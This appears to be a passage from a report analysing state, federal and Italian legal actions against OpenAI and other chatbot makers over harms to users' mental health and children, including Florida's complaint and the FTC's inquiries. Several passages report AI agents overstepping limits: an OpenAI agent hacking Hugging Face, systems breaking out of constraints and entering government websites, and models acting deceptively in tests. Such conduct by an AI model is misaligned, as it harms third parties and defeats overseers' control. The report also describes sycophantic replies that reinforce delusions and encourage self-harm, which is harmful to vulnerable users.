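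California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, a children's safety law named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires mental-health resources and safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. Companies such as OpenAI could be liable for failing to act. If parental alerts don't arrive, as happened in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, the operator could then be violating the law.

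OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that it "strongly supports" SB 1119. This suggests that the company expects the bill to apply to ChatGPT, although the letter doesn't settle the question. A June version of the bill also required independent child-safety audits and let the attorney general obtain a confidential copy of the audit report for cause, according to CalMatters. This would give officials some of the evidence they otherwise need a subpoena to get. California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January, so SB 1119 was not yet a basis for enforcement in December 2026.

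### Criminal law

The attorneys general who wrote in December 2025 also suggested that some chatbot conversations might break criminal laws. They named offences such as encouraging someone to commit a crime, coercing someone into suicide and corrupting a minor, as well as giving mental-health advice without a licence. One case they cited was *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself.

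Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, which a language model can't have in law. Prosecutors would have to show that the company or its employees had one, for example because they knew of a serious danger and consciously ignored it. They would also have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit. Some licensing laws may avoid part of this problem because they don't require an intent to harm, but officials would still have to show that a chatbot's reply counts as professional practice rather than general information.

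### Supervision of charities

OpenAI is unusual among chatbot developers because a nonprofit controls it. The nonprofit began in 2015 as a Delaware corporation whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general supervise charities because a charity's beneficiaries usually can't do it themselves. Delaware's attorney general represents those beneficiaries, and a California statute gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. California's authority extends to charities from other states that operate or hold assets there, as OpenAI does.

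This power became important in practice when OpenAI tried to restructure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with Bonta's office, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Fortune reported that a group including former employees warned in an open letter that the plan would strip both attorneys general of their oversight.

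OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board had decided to leave the nonprofit in control, after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The for-profit arm would instead become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

The two offices were still reviewing the new plan when the Raine family sued and news of the Connecticut killing broke. On September 5, 2025, days after meeting OpenAI's lawyers, Bonta and Jennings sent the company a letter about the deaths. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They called the deaths unacceptable and argued that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. They said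 their offices would enforce this requirement.

That argument makes the safety of ChatGPT's users a question of charity law. It has some merit, since a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity should care whether its main product harms people. But courts generally give a charity's directors wide discretion over how to pursue its mission. To win a lawsuit, an attorney general would probably need evidence that the directors had put money before the mission or failed to pay attention to a serious risk, and a dangerous reply from ChatGPT wouldn't be enough by itself.

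The restructuring gave the officials stronger leverage, because they could have gone to court to oppose it. Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that September. Bonta felt that Altman was "authentically committed" to addressing the concerns, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had by then announced parental controls, but the announcement came after the Raine lawsuit, so the officials don't deserve all the credit.

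In late October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring. OpenAI accepted several conditions that bear on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the directors of the public benefit corporation may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
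- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's, whose meetings he may attend.
- The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.

In a 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give at least 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.

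Only one condition mentions teenagers, and the promise it makes is weak. It sets no test or deadline, and the word "continue" implies that OpenAI's existing measures might satisfy it. The committee's power to stop a release is much stronger, but it helps only if the members use it. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

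The officials also gave up some bargaining power by letting the transaction proceed, but they kept the right to act. The California memorandum states that it doesn't affect either side's rights in other litigation, that Bonta waives none of his rights, and that his decision depended on OpenAI having given accurate information. Neither state approved ChatGPT as safe. Charity law gives officials no comparable power over Google, Meta or Anthropic, because no charity controls them.

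### The joint letters

Attorneys general can also act together. On August 25, 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about children's safety, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, along with developers of companion chatbots such as Character Technologies. The letter was prompted by reports that Meta's chatbots had engaged in romantic role-play with children. The attorneys general asked companies to adopt guardrails against sexualising children and to treat young users as a parent would. They warned that companies that knowingly harm children "will answer for it."

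A second letter, on December 9, was far more detailed. Its 42 signatories listed deaths, hospital admissions for psychosis and other incidents that press reports had linked to chatbots, and asked for 16 changes. They wanted companies to:

- test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and recall products if they couldn't stop dangerous ones;
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type;
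- notify users who had seen potentially harmful outputs;
- let independent researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval;
- separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and tie executives' performance reviews to safety;
- publish a protocol for when they would report self-harm, drug use or threats to parents, police or mental-health professionals.

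The signatories asked each company to commit to their requests by January 16, 2026. Some of the requests would be hard to carry out as written, because the letter defines a "delusional output" as any output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. A wrong date in a history essay would count. Most of the letter's examples of unsafe conversations with children come from one advocacy group's tests of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, so they show little about ChatGPT or Claude.

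Neither letter is binding, because an attorney general can't create a legal duty by asking for one. A company didn't break the law merely by ignoring the January deadline. But the letters could matter in a later case. A company that received the December letter would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the risk of sycophancy. If a company published a written commitment to make changes, a court could treat that commitment as a promise to consumers.

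### The multistate subpoena of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. Méndez and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, reported the subpoena, citing an unnamed source, and The Wall Street Journal saw the document. Tom's Hardware puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general, while Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, says only "several states". Forty-two attorneys general also signed the December letter, but the two groups may not have the same members.

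Officials had not announced the investigation, and their legal theories aren't public. The table lists each reported category of documents with a question those documents could help answer.

| Documents about | A question they could help answer | Possible legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Did OpenAI's safety claims match what it knew? | Deception |
| Engagement and retention | Did OpenAI keep features that held users' attention after learning that they harmed some people? | Unfairness |
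| Consumer and health data | Did OpenAI use what people confided in ways it hadn't disclosed? | Deception, privacy law |
| Minors | Did OpenAI know that children under 13 were using ChatGPT, and how many minors did it miss? | Children's privacy, chatbot statutes |
| Seniors | Did OpenAI know of particular risks to older users? | Unfairness, added penalties in some states |
| Deep learning models | What did tests find before each release, and was a safer design available? | Unfairness, product safety |
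| Sycophancy | When did OpenAI learn of the danger, and whom did it warn? | Unfairness, failure to warn |
| Internal policies | Did staff follow the safety procedures that OpenAI described to the public? | Deception, chatbot statutes |

"Advertising" could mean OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT or the adverts it shows to users. The second meaning would raise the question of whether OpenAI used personal conversations to choose adverts.

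The documents would be most useful in combination. For example, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite some expert testers' doubts. Officials could compare the testers' notes with the messages of the people who approved the release. The case for unfairness would be strong if those people knew of a danger and released the update anyway to increase use, but much weaker if they misread mild complaints about tone.

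A subpoena could also produce the figures that outside researchers lack, such as the error rates of OpenAI's crisis detector.

OpenAI responded that it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general. It cited its age prediction, parental tools and ban on advertising that targets children. No finding or settlement from the investigation seems to be public.

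### Secrecy, privacy and jurisdiction

Training methods and safety thresholds can be valuable trade secrets. In New York, a company usually still has to hand them over, but it can negotiate limits on who sees them and ask the state to withhold them from public-records requests. Officials therefore see far more than the public does, and if they close the case quietly, the evidence may never become public.

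Users' conversations are even more sensitive. An official who wants to know how ChatGPT responds to suicidal people would learn most from real chats, but those users didn't agree to let the state read them. The federal Stored Communications Act stops some online services from giving the government the contents of users' messages without a warrant. Lawyers can argue over whether the Act covers conversations in which the service itself writes the replies. Officials can avoid much of the problem by asking for statistics, samples with names removed, or the chats of users who consent. But removing names offers limited protection, because the details of a long personal conversation can identify someone.

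A state can enforce only its own laws and the federal laws, such as COPPA, that authorize states to enforce them. It must also show a sufficient connection between the company's conduct and the state, which is easy when residents use the product every day. To enforce a subpoena against a company based elsewhere, a state may need help from another state's courts. Forming a coalition reduces these difficulties because the states can share documents and negotiate together, but they must still apply different tests of unfairness to the same facts.

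### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could displace much of this state authority, but it had not done so as of late November 2026. An attempt to ban state AI laws failed in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

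An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a valid federal law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that might help the task force do so. The statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

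Federal pressure can affect state law even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it with a milder law before any court decided the cases. A legislature may prefer weakening a law to spending years defending it, although Colorado had other reasons to reconsider, including complaints from businesses.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a June 2026 draft from the bill's two sponsors proposed overriding state laws for three years. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and protections for minors. In November, one sponsor, Representative Lori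 Trahan, proposed a further change that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

Neither version would do much to stop the investigations described here. Laws against deceptive and unfair practices apply to every business, and so do the rules on charities. SB 1119 protects minors, but its audit requirement could lead to a dispute if the final law kept it and Congress passed the bill without Trahan's change. Chatbot rules that protect adults are more open to challenge, because a court would have to decide whether a duty such as publishing a suicide protocol counts as transparency about risks.

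## What US states allege against OpenAI

By late October 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida sued first, on June 1. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14, and Texas followed on October 23, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These lawsuits are separate from the multistate investigation that led to New York's subpoena. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on whether any state's factual claims are true.

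### Florida's ten counts

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a *Complaint* (2026) in a state court in Highlands County. It names the OpenAI nonprofit, four affiliated companies and Sam Altman as defendants.

| Count | Legal claim | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practice | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate tests, warnings or age checks |
| 2 | Unconscionable practice | It gave users, including children, no real choice about its terms and misled them about safety |
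| 3 | Deceptive practice | It falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, capable and adequately tested |
| 4 | Unfair practice, based on COPPA | It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5 | Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing and marketing ChatGPT |
| 6 | Gross negligence | It consciously disregarded a serious danger |
| 7 | Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than users would expect, and safer designs were feasible |
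| 8 | Failure to warn | It gave no adequate warning about self-harm, violence, addiction or cognitive decline |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | It told families that ChatGPT helped keep teenagers safe |
| 10 | Public nuisance | All this conduct together damaged public health and safety |

The first four counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Count 1 lists ten practices, such as offering features that promote compulsive use. Florida applies the older, looser test of unfairness but argues that the harm would also meet the federal test.

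Count 2 repeats most of that list and looks weaker. Florida courts call a contract unconscionable only if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. Users must accept OpenAI's terms to use ChatGPT, but the same is true of most consumer software. Florida does not identify any particular term as unreasonable, and instead repeats its allegations that OpenAI misled people and lacked safeguards.

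The main difficulty with count 4 is proving what OpenAI knew. Florida alleges, without citing a source, that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and argues that OpenAI must know this from widespread press coverage. But general awareness that children use a product may not amount to the actual knowledge that COPPA requires.

For count 7, Florida describes the safer alternatives only broadly, as a chatbot without the harmful features or one that had undergone the testing OpenAI's scientists wanted. A jury would probably want more detail. A weakness of count 10 is that most chatbot harms happen to individuals in private. Florida's best answer may be the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. The gunman had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, and his attack endangered people who had never used it.

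### OpenAI's claims and the evidence against them

Florida quotes OpenAI's website, social media posts and advertisements, then contrasts them with research, press reports and other lawsuits.

| What OpenAI claimed | What Florida cites against it |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI allegedly tested GPT-4o for one week, and gave a safety team 1% to 2% of its computing power after promising 20% |
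| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Campaigners posing as teenagers obtained dangerous advice, and Adam Raine died |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health | In a randomised study, people using chatbots diagnosed conditions no better than people without them |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts" | Chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about news, and lawyers filed court papers citing invented cases |

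A court may struggle to find the first statement false, because it describes a priority, and a company can disagree with its own staff about how much testing is enough. The last statement sounds like sales talk. The posts about health are more concrete, and Florida complains that they didn't mention ChatGPT's errors. OpenAI does warn users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so a court would have to decide whether that warning corrects the impression the posts gave.

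Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The warning is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but weaker evidence that it hid the danger, because the company published the report, although few parents read technical reports.

### One allegation from beginning to end

The statement about teenagers is the easiest to trace through the complaint:

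1. OpenAI posted on LinkedIn that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. Florida's lawyers found the post online on June 1, 2026, and don't state when OpenAI published it.
2. Florida argues that the post assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.
3. To show that this was misleading, Florida cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning before offering detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. Florida also cites the Raine family's complaint.
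4. Florida argues that safety matters to families deciding whether to use ChatGPT, which would make the statement material.
5. It alleges that Florida minors then used ChatGPT and suffered self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline.

In count 3, the test and the Raine case are meant to show that the statement was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, which is the central element of deception.

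The evidence doesn't fully match the statement. "Helps keep teens safe" is a weaker claim than "is safe for teens", which is how Florida restates it in count 9. Adam Raine died in April 2025 and the campaign group published its test that August, both before OpenAI introduced parental controls and age prediction. If the post was about those later protections, the earlier failures can't show that it was false. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of teenage accounts would be more relevant because they examined the newer safeguards, but they began after Florida sued.

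The phrase "by default" is probably the part of the post most open to challenge. A teenager who claims to be an adult gets the default protections only if OpenAI's age prediction identifies them as a minor, and parents receive alerts only if the family has linked its accounts. Florida makes the point about linked accounts. It also claims that free ChatGPT has no age check "whatsoever", but doesn't mention age prediction, which OpenAI had begun rolling out five months earlier.

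Count 9 alleges fraud over the same post, which is harder to prove. Fraud in Florida generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false and that someone relied on it and suffered as a result. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known the statement was false, and it names no parent who saw the post. Count 3 avoids both difficulties because deception depends on how a reasonable consumer would probably understand the statement. Even the penalties for willful violations require only that the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

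### Where the evidence comes from

Florida's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. They make every other allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they think it is true but don't know it first-hand. The internal material they quote, such as the OpenAI president's diary and testimony from former board members, comes from press reports and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. None of it appears to come from documents Florida obtained itself.

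The accounts of individual deaths come largely from families' lawsuits and news articles. The lawsuits include the Raine case and one by the parents of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe. The complaint even quotes the Florida State gunman's chat logs from a suit by a victim's widow, although state prosecutors had reviewed the logs themselves. OpenAI was still contesting the widow's suit in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

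*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition also cites private suits by parents. One concerns a child's suicide and another a fatal combination of drugs. An account doesn't become better supported when several states repeat it, because they would also repeat any error in the original complaint.

The published research is more independent, but some of it doesn't support Florida's claims. Florida cites Fang and colleagues' 28-day trial as evidence that people who spent more time with ChatGPT became lonelier and more dependent. Florida calls it an MIT Media Lab study, though OpenAI helped run it. The trial also didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT, so it can't show that longer use caused either problem.

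Other studies in the complaint concern companion chatbots or combine many products. A Drexel University study of addiction analysed teenagers' posts about AI companions. A widely quoted example, in which a chatbot encouraged a girl who was hearing voices to go into the woods, also comes from research on companions. These studies support a general worry about young people and chatbots, but they are weak evidence specifically about ChatGPT. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT directly, but it is a campaign group and its test is more than a year old.

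### The claim against Sam Altman

Florida sues Altman personally on every count except fraud. To hold an officer liable for a company's unlawful conduct, a state generally has to show that the officer took part in it or controlled it, and Florida alleges that Altman did both. It claims that he chose which ChatGPT features to release and "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. OpenAI had allegedly moved the launch to the day before a Google release.

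If Florida can prove it, the GPT-4o decision would be its best evidence against Altman, because it connects him to a specific product that several of the people named in the complaint used. But the complaint's only source for that passage is a news article quoting an unnamed employee. The decision also came almost a year before April 2025, when OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats and released its sycophantic update. Longer testing before the May 2024 launch might not have caught problems that arose from later changes.

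Much of the remaining material is about Altman's character. Florida describes his earlier companies, his removal by OpenAI's board in November 2023 and his return days later. Of the 32 footnotes in this part of the complaint, 21 cite a single *New Yorker* article. Some of the allegations concern safety. For example, Altman allegedly told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. This might show that he was willing to mislead people about safety, but the board members weren't consumers protected by Florida's consumer law.

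### What Florida wants, and what the courts have done

Florida asks for penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, damages (including punitive damages) and permanent court orders. One order would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notice and verifiable parental consent. Another would forbid it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them.

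The defendants moved Florida's case to federal court, but in September 2026 a federal judge sent it back. According to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026), the judge reasoned that Florida's claims arose under state law even where they depended on a breach of a federal statute, and that federal law did not displace them so completely as to turn them into federal claims. Florida had anticipated this dispute and stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claim. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

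On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he wanted to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The motion raised harm to young people, and *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that it also cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken out of their constraints, hacked other organisations' servers and entered government websites.

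A judge deciding such a motion usually considers whether the state is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and whether the order would serve the public. The request about minors fits the June complaint fairly well, though OpenAI would need a reliable way to identify minors. The request about model development is harder to justify on that complaint, which contains no allegations about autonomous agents. It would also let one state's court restrict research in California that affects users everywhere.

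No ruling on the motion seems to be public. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), a timeline of the case, lists the motion as the latest event and the case as "under deliberation".

Florida is also pursuing a criminal investigation. Uthmeier announced an inquiry into OpenAI on April 9, linking it to the Florida State shooting, as Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The state's prosecutors opened the criminal investigation later that spring, after reviewing the gunman's conversations. The Florida Attorney General's office described the investigation as ongoing on June 1 in *Florida AG files lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman for deceptive practices*. It doesn't appear to have announced any charges against OpenAI since.

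### The eight lawsuits of October 14

The eight states that sued in October make much the same central argument. According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. All eight rely on state consumer protection law and also allege a public nuisance.

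The states' allegations differ more in emphasis than in legal theory. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The Raine family similarly claims that ChatGPT kept their son from confiding in them. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting young people's data. Idaho goes furthest, writing of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

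The table separates the allegations about users' mental health from the rest.

| Allegation | Florida | October suits | About users' mental health? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcing delusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imitating friendship or compassion to win trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helping users plan violence | Yes | Yes | In part, since some attackers were deluded |
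| Giving dangerous medical advice | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Collecting children's data unlawfully | Yes | Arkansas and Montana | No |
| Losing control of autonomous agents | Only in the September motion | Yes | No |

The last allegation is based on an incident discovered in July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In August a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely. In the October suits, the states also seek to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets certain conditions.

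The hacking may help the states argue that OpenAI exaggerated how carefully it tests its models, an allegation they also make about ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence of whether ChatGPT made anyone's delusions worse. Combining the two subjects could make any result harder to interpret. For example, a large penalty for unlawful data collection or misleading statements about agents would not be a finding that ChatGPT had harmed users' mental health.

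The states could have sued together, but Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said separate suits let each state use its own consumer fraud law. Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's attorney general, wanted parents from his state on the jury. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, argued that waiting for Congress would be "foolish", because most of the more than 150 bills submitted there had not even received a committee vote, according to Opsahl. Separate cases also give the states several chances to win, and OpenAI could defeat one state's claims without affecting another's.

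### The Meta cases as a model

The states have used consumer protection law against social media companies for several years. They sued Meta over how it designed Facebook and Instagram and what it told the public about safety, rather than over what users posted. They could then demand internal documents, seek a separate penalty for each violation and use the prospect of a trial to press for changes.

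This approach has won large sums from Meta. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) credits it with winning $942 million, a figure that seems to refer to New Mexico's separate case. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolving claims by nearly every state.

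How a court counts violations can matter more than the size of each penalty. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, a total of $942 million would require 94,200 violations. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so penalties could total well over $942 million if a court counted each misled user separately. If the court counted ten misleading posts as ten violations, the maximum would be $100,000.

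The comparison with Meta is weak in several respects. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, all but one of them Republicans, while 42 joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The multistate investigation may lead to more suits. The states suing Meta also had its internal research on teenagers, which a former employee had leaked in 2021, while Florida's complaint relies mostly on public material. New York's subpoena could narrow this gap in evidence.

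It may also be harder to prove that ChatGPT is addictive. Meta earned money from advertising, so it had a direct reason to keep teenagers scrolling. OpenAI reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. Florida alleges that OpenAI wants longer conversations because they provide training data and lead people to buy subscriptions. It cites Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly told to upgrade to a paid plan to continue work on a delusional mathematical theory. His case supports the allegation, but one conversation can't show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do this.

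In one respect, the states may have a stronger case against OpenAI than against Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own replies, whereas most harmful material on Facebook and Instagram came from other users. This difference also affects OpenAI's legal defences.

Kentucky had already adapted the approach to chatbots by suing Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the state's law firm had played a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation. Florida has also hired an outside firm. Character.AI is a companion chatbot, but OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general tool, so the states have to show that ChatGPT encouraged emotional relationships anyway or that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading.

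### OpenAI's reply

In response to the October suits, OpenAI told Platformer that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system could be perfect. It cited the product's current parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate limits on the model. It also asked for industry-wide rules, "not just one company". On the agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident, according to Fortune.

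Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird answered that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that", Opsahl reports. Altman's remark fits reasonably well with how societies treat cars and medicines, but carmakers and drug companies still have to describe the dangers honestly, and the states accuse OpenAI of failing to do so.

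OpenAI's strongest factual point is that much of the evidence is old. Fortune notes that all the allegations in the October suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The company added alerts about eating disorders in September and released GPT-6 Astra, which scored better than its predecessor on OpenAI's own self-harm tests. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's findings on missed crisis referrals partly support this claim.

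OpenAI's safety improvements matter most to the court orders the states want, because a judge has less reason to order a change that OpenAI has already made, if it works. They matter much less to the claims for penalties, which depend on what OpenAI knew and what it told consumers at the time. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier fault, but often allow them as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. OpenAI may therefore find it difficult to promote its new safeguards while arguing that it could not have introduced them sooner.

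## How federal and foreign regulators have assessed the risks

Several federal and foreign regulators have examined the same products under different laws. Most have focused on children's access to chatbots rather than on delusions or emotional dependence in adults. None seems to have found that a general-purpose chatbot damaged anyone's mental health.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' possible harm to children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic or Microsoft (FTC, 2025).

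The FTC issued orders under section 6(b) of its governing act, which lets it require companies to file written answers for a study. It asked the companies how they make money from users' engagement, test for harm before and after release, inform parents of the risks, enforce age limits and use what people reveal in conversation. The orders also sought figures on users' ages, the time they spent with companion chatbots and how often minors had sexual exchanges with the chatbots, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*.

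In an enforcement case, the FTC has to allege that a company broke a particular law, and it can seek an order to change the product or, for some violations, a penalty. A 6(b) study involves no accusation, though companies must answer the FTC's questions. The FTC usually ends the study with a report describing the industry, without deciding whether anyone acted illegally. If the answers suggest a violation, it can open a separate case.

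Fifteen months later, no report on chatbots seems to be public. That is not unusually slow. The FTC (2025) published its staff report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2025, after a study of about a year. An earlier study of social media and video streaming took almost four years. But chatbots change so quickly that a report in 2027 might mostly describe products that have already been replaced. The study also covers only young people's use of chatbots as companions, so it may reveal little about adults such as Stein-Erik Soelberg.

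### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, the federal equivalent of the states' subpoenas. Unlike the 2025 orders, these demands help the agency gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

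The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Curi (2026) also reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the agency did not name them. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

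This investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests. Suicide, delusions and dependence don't appear in press accounts of it. The documents could still be relevant, since OpenAI's marketing includes its promises to parents, and its records on safeguards may cover crisis detection. So far, nothing public suggests that the FTC is using this investigation to assess mental-health harm.

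### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted much earlier. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to build suitable safeguards into their products.

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. The Garante opened an inquiry, and on March 30 it issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which included asking users their age and submitting a plan for verifying it.

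ChatGPT returned about a month after the block. By then OpenAI was asking new users for a date of birth, turning away anyone who gave an age under 13, and asking those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that they had a parent's consent. In September it told the Garante that an outside company, Yoti, would check ages using identity documents or selfies. Yoti's estimates from selfies were off by an average of 1.79 years, a large error for software that has to distinguish a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

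The Garante's final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), imposed a fine of €15 million and a six-month public information campaign. Most of the breaches it found concerned training data, transparency and the March bug. Its reasoning on age checks was as follows:

1. OpenAI's terms allowed people aged 13 to 17 to use ChatGPT only with a parent's permission.
2. On March 30, 2023, anyone could sign up without an age check, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether a user was a minor or whether a parent had agreed.
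3. OpenAI's legal basis for processing users' data to provide the service was its contract with them, but it couldn't show that its contracts with minors were valid.
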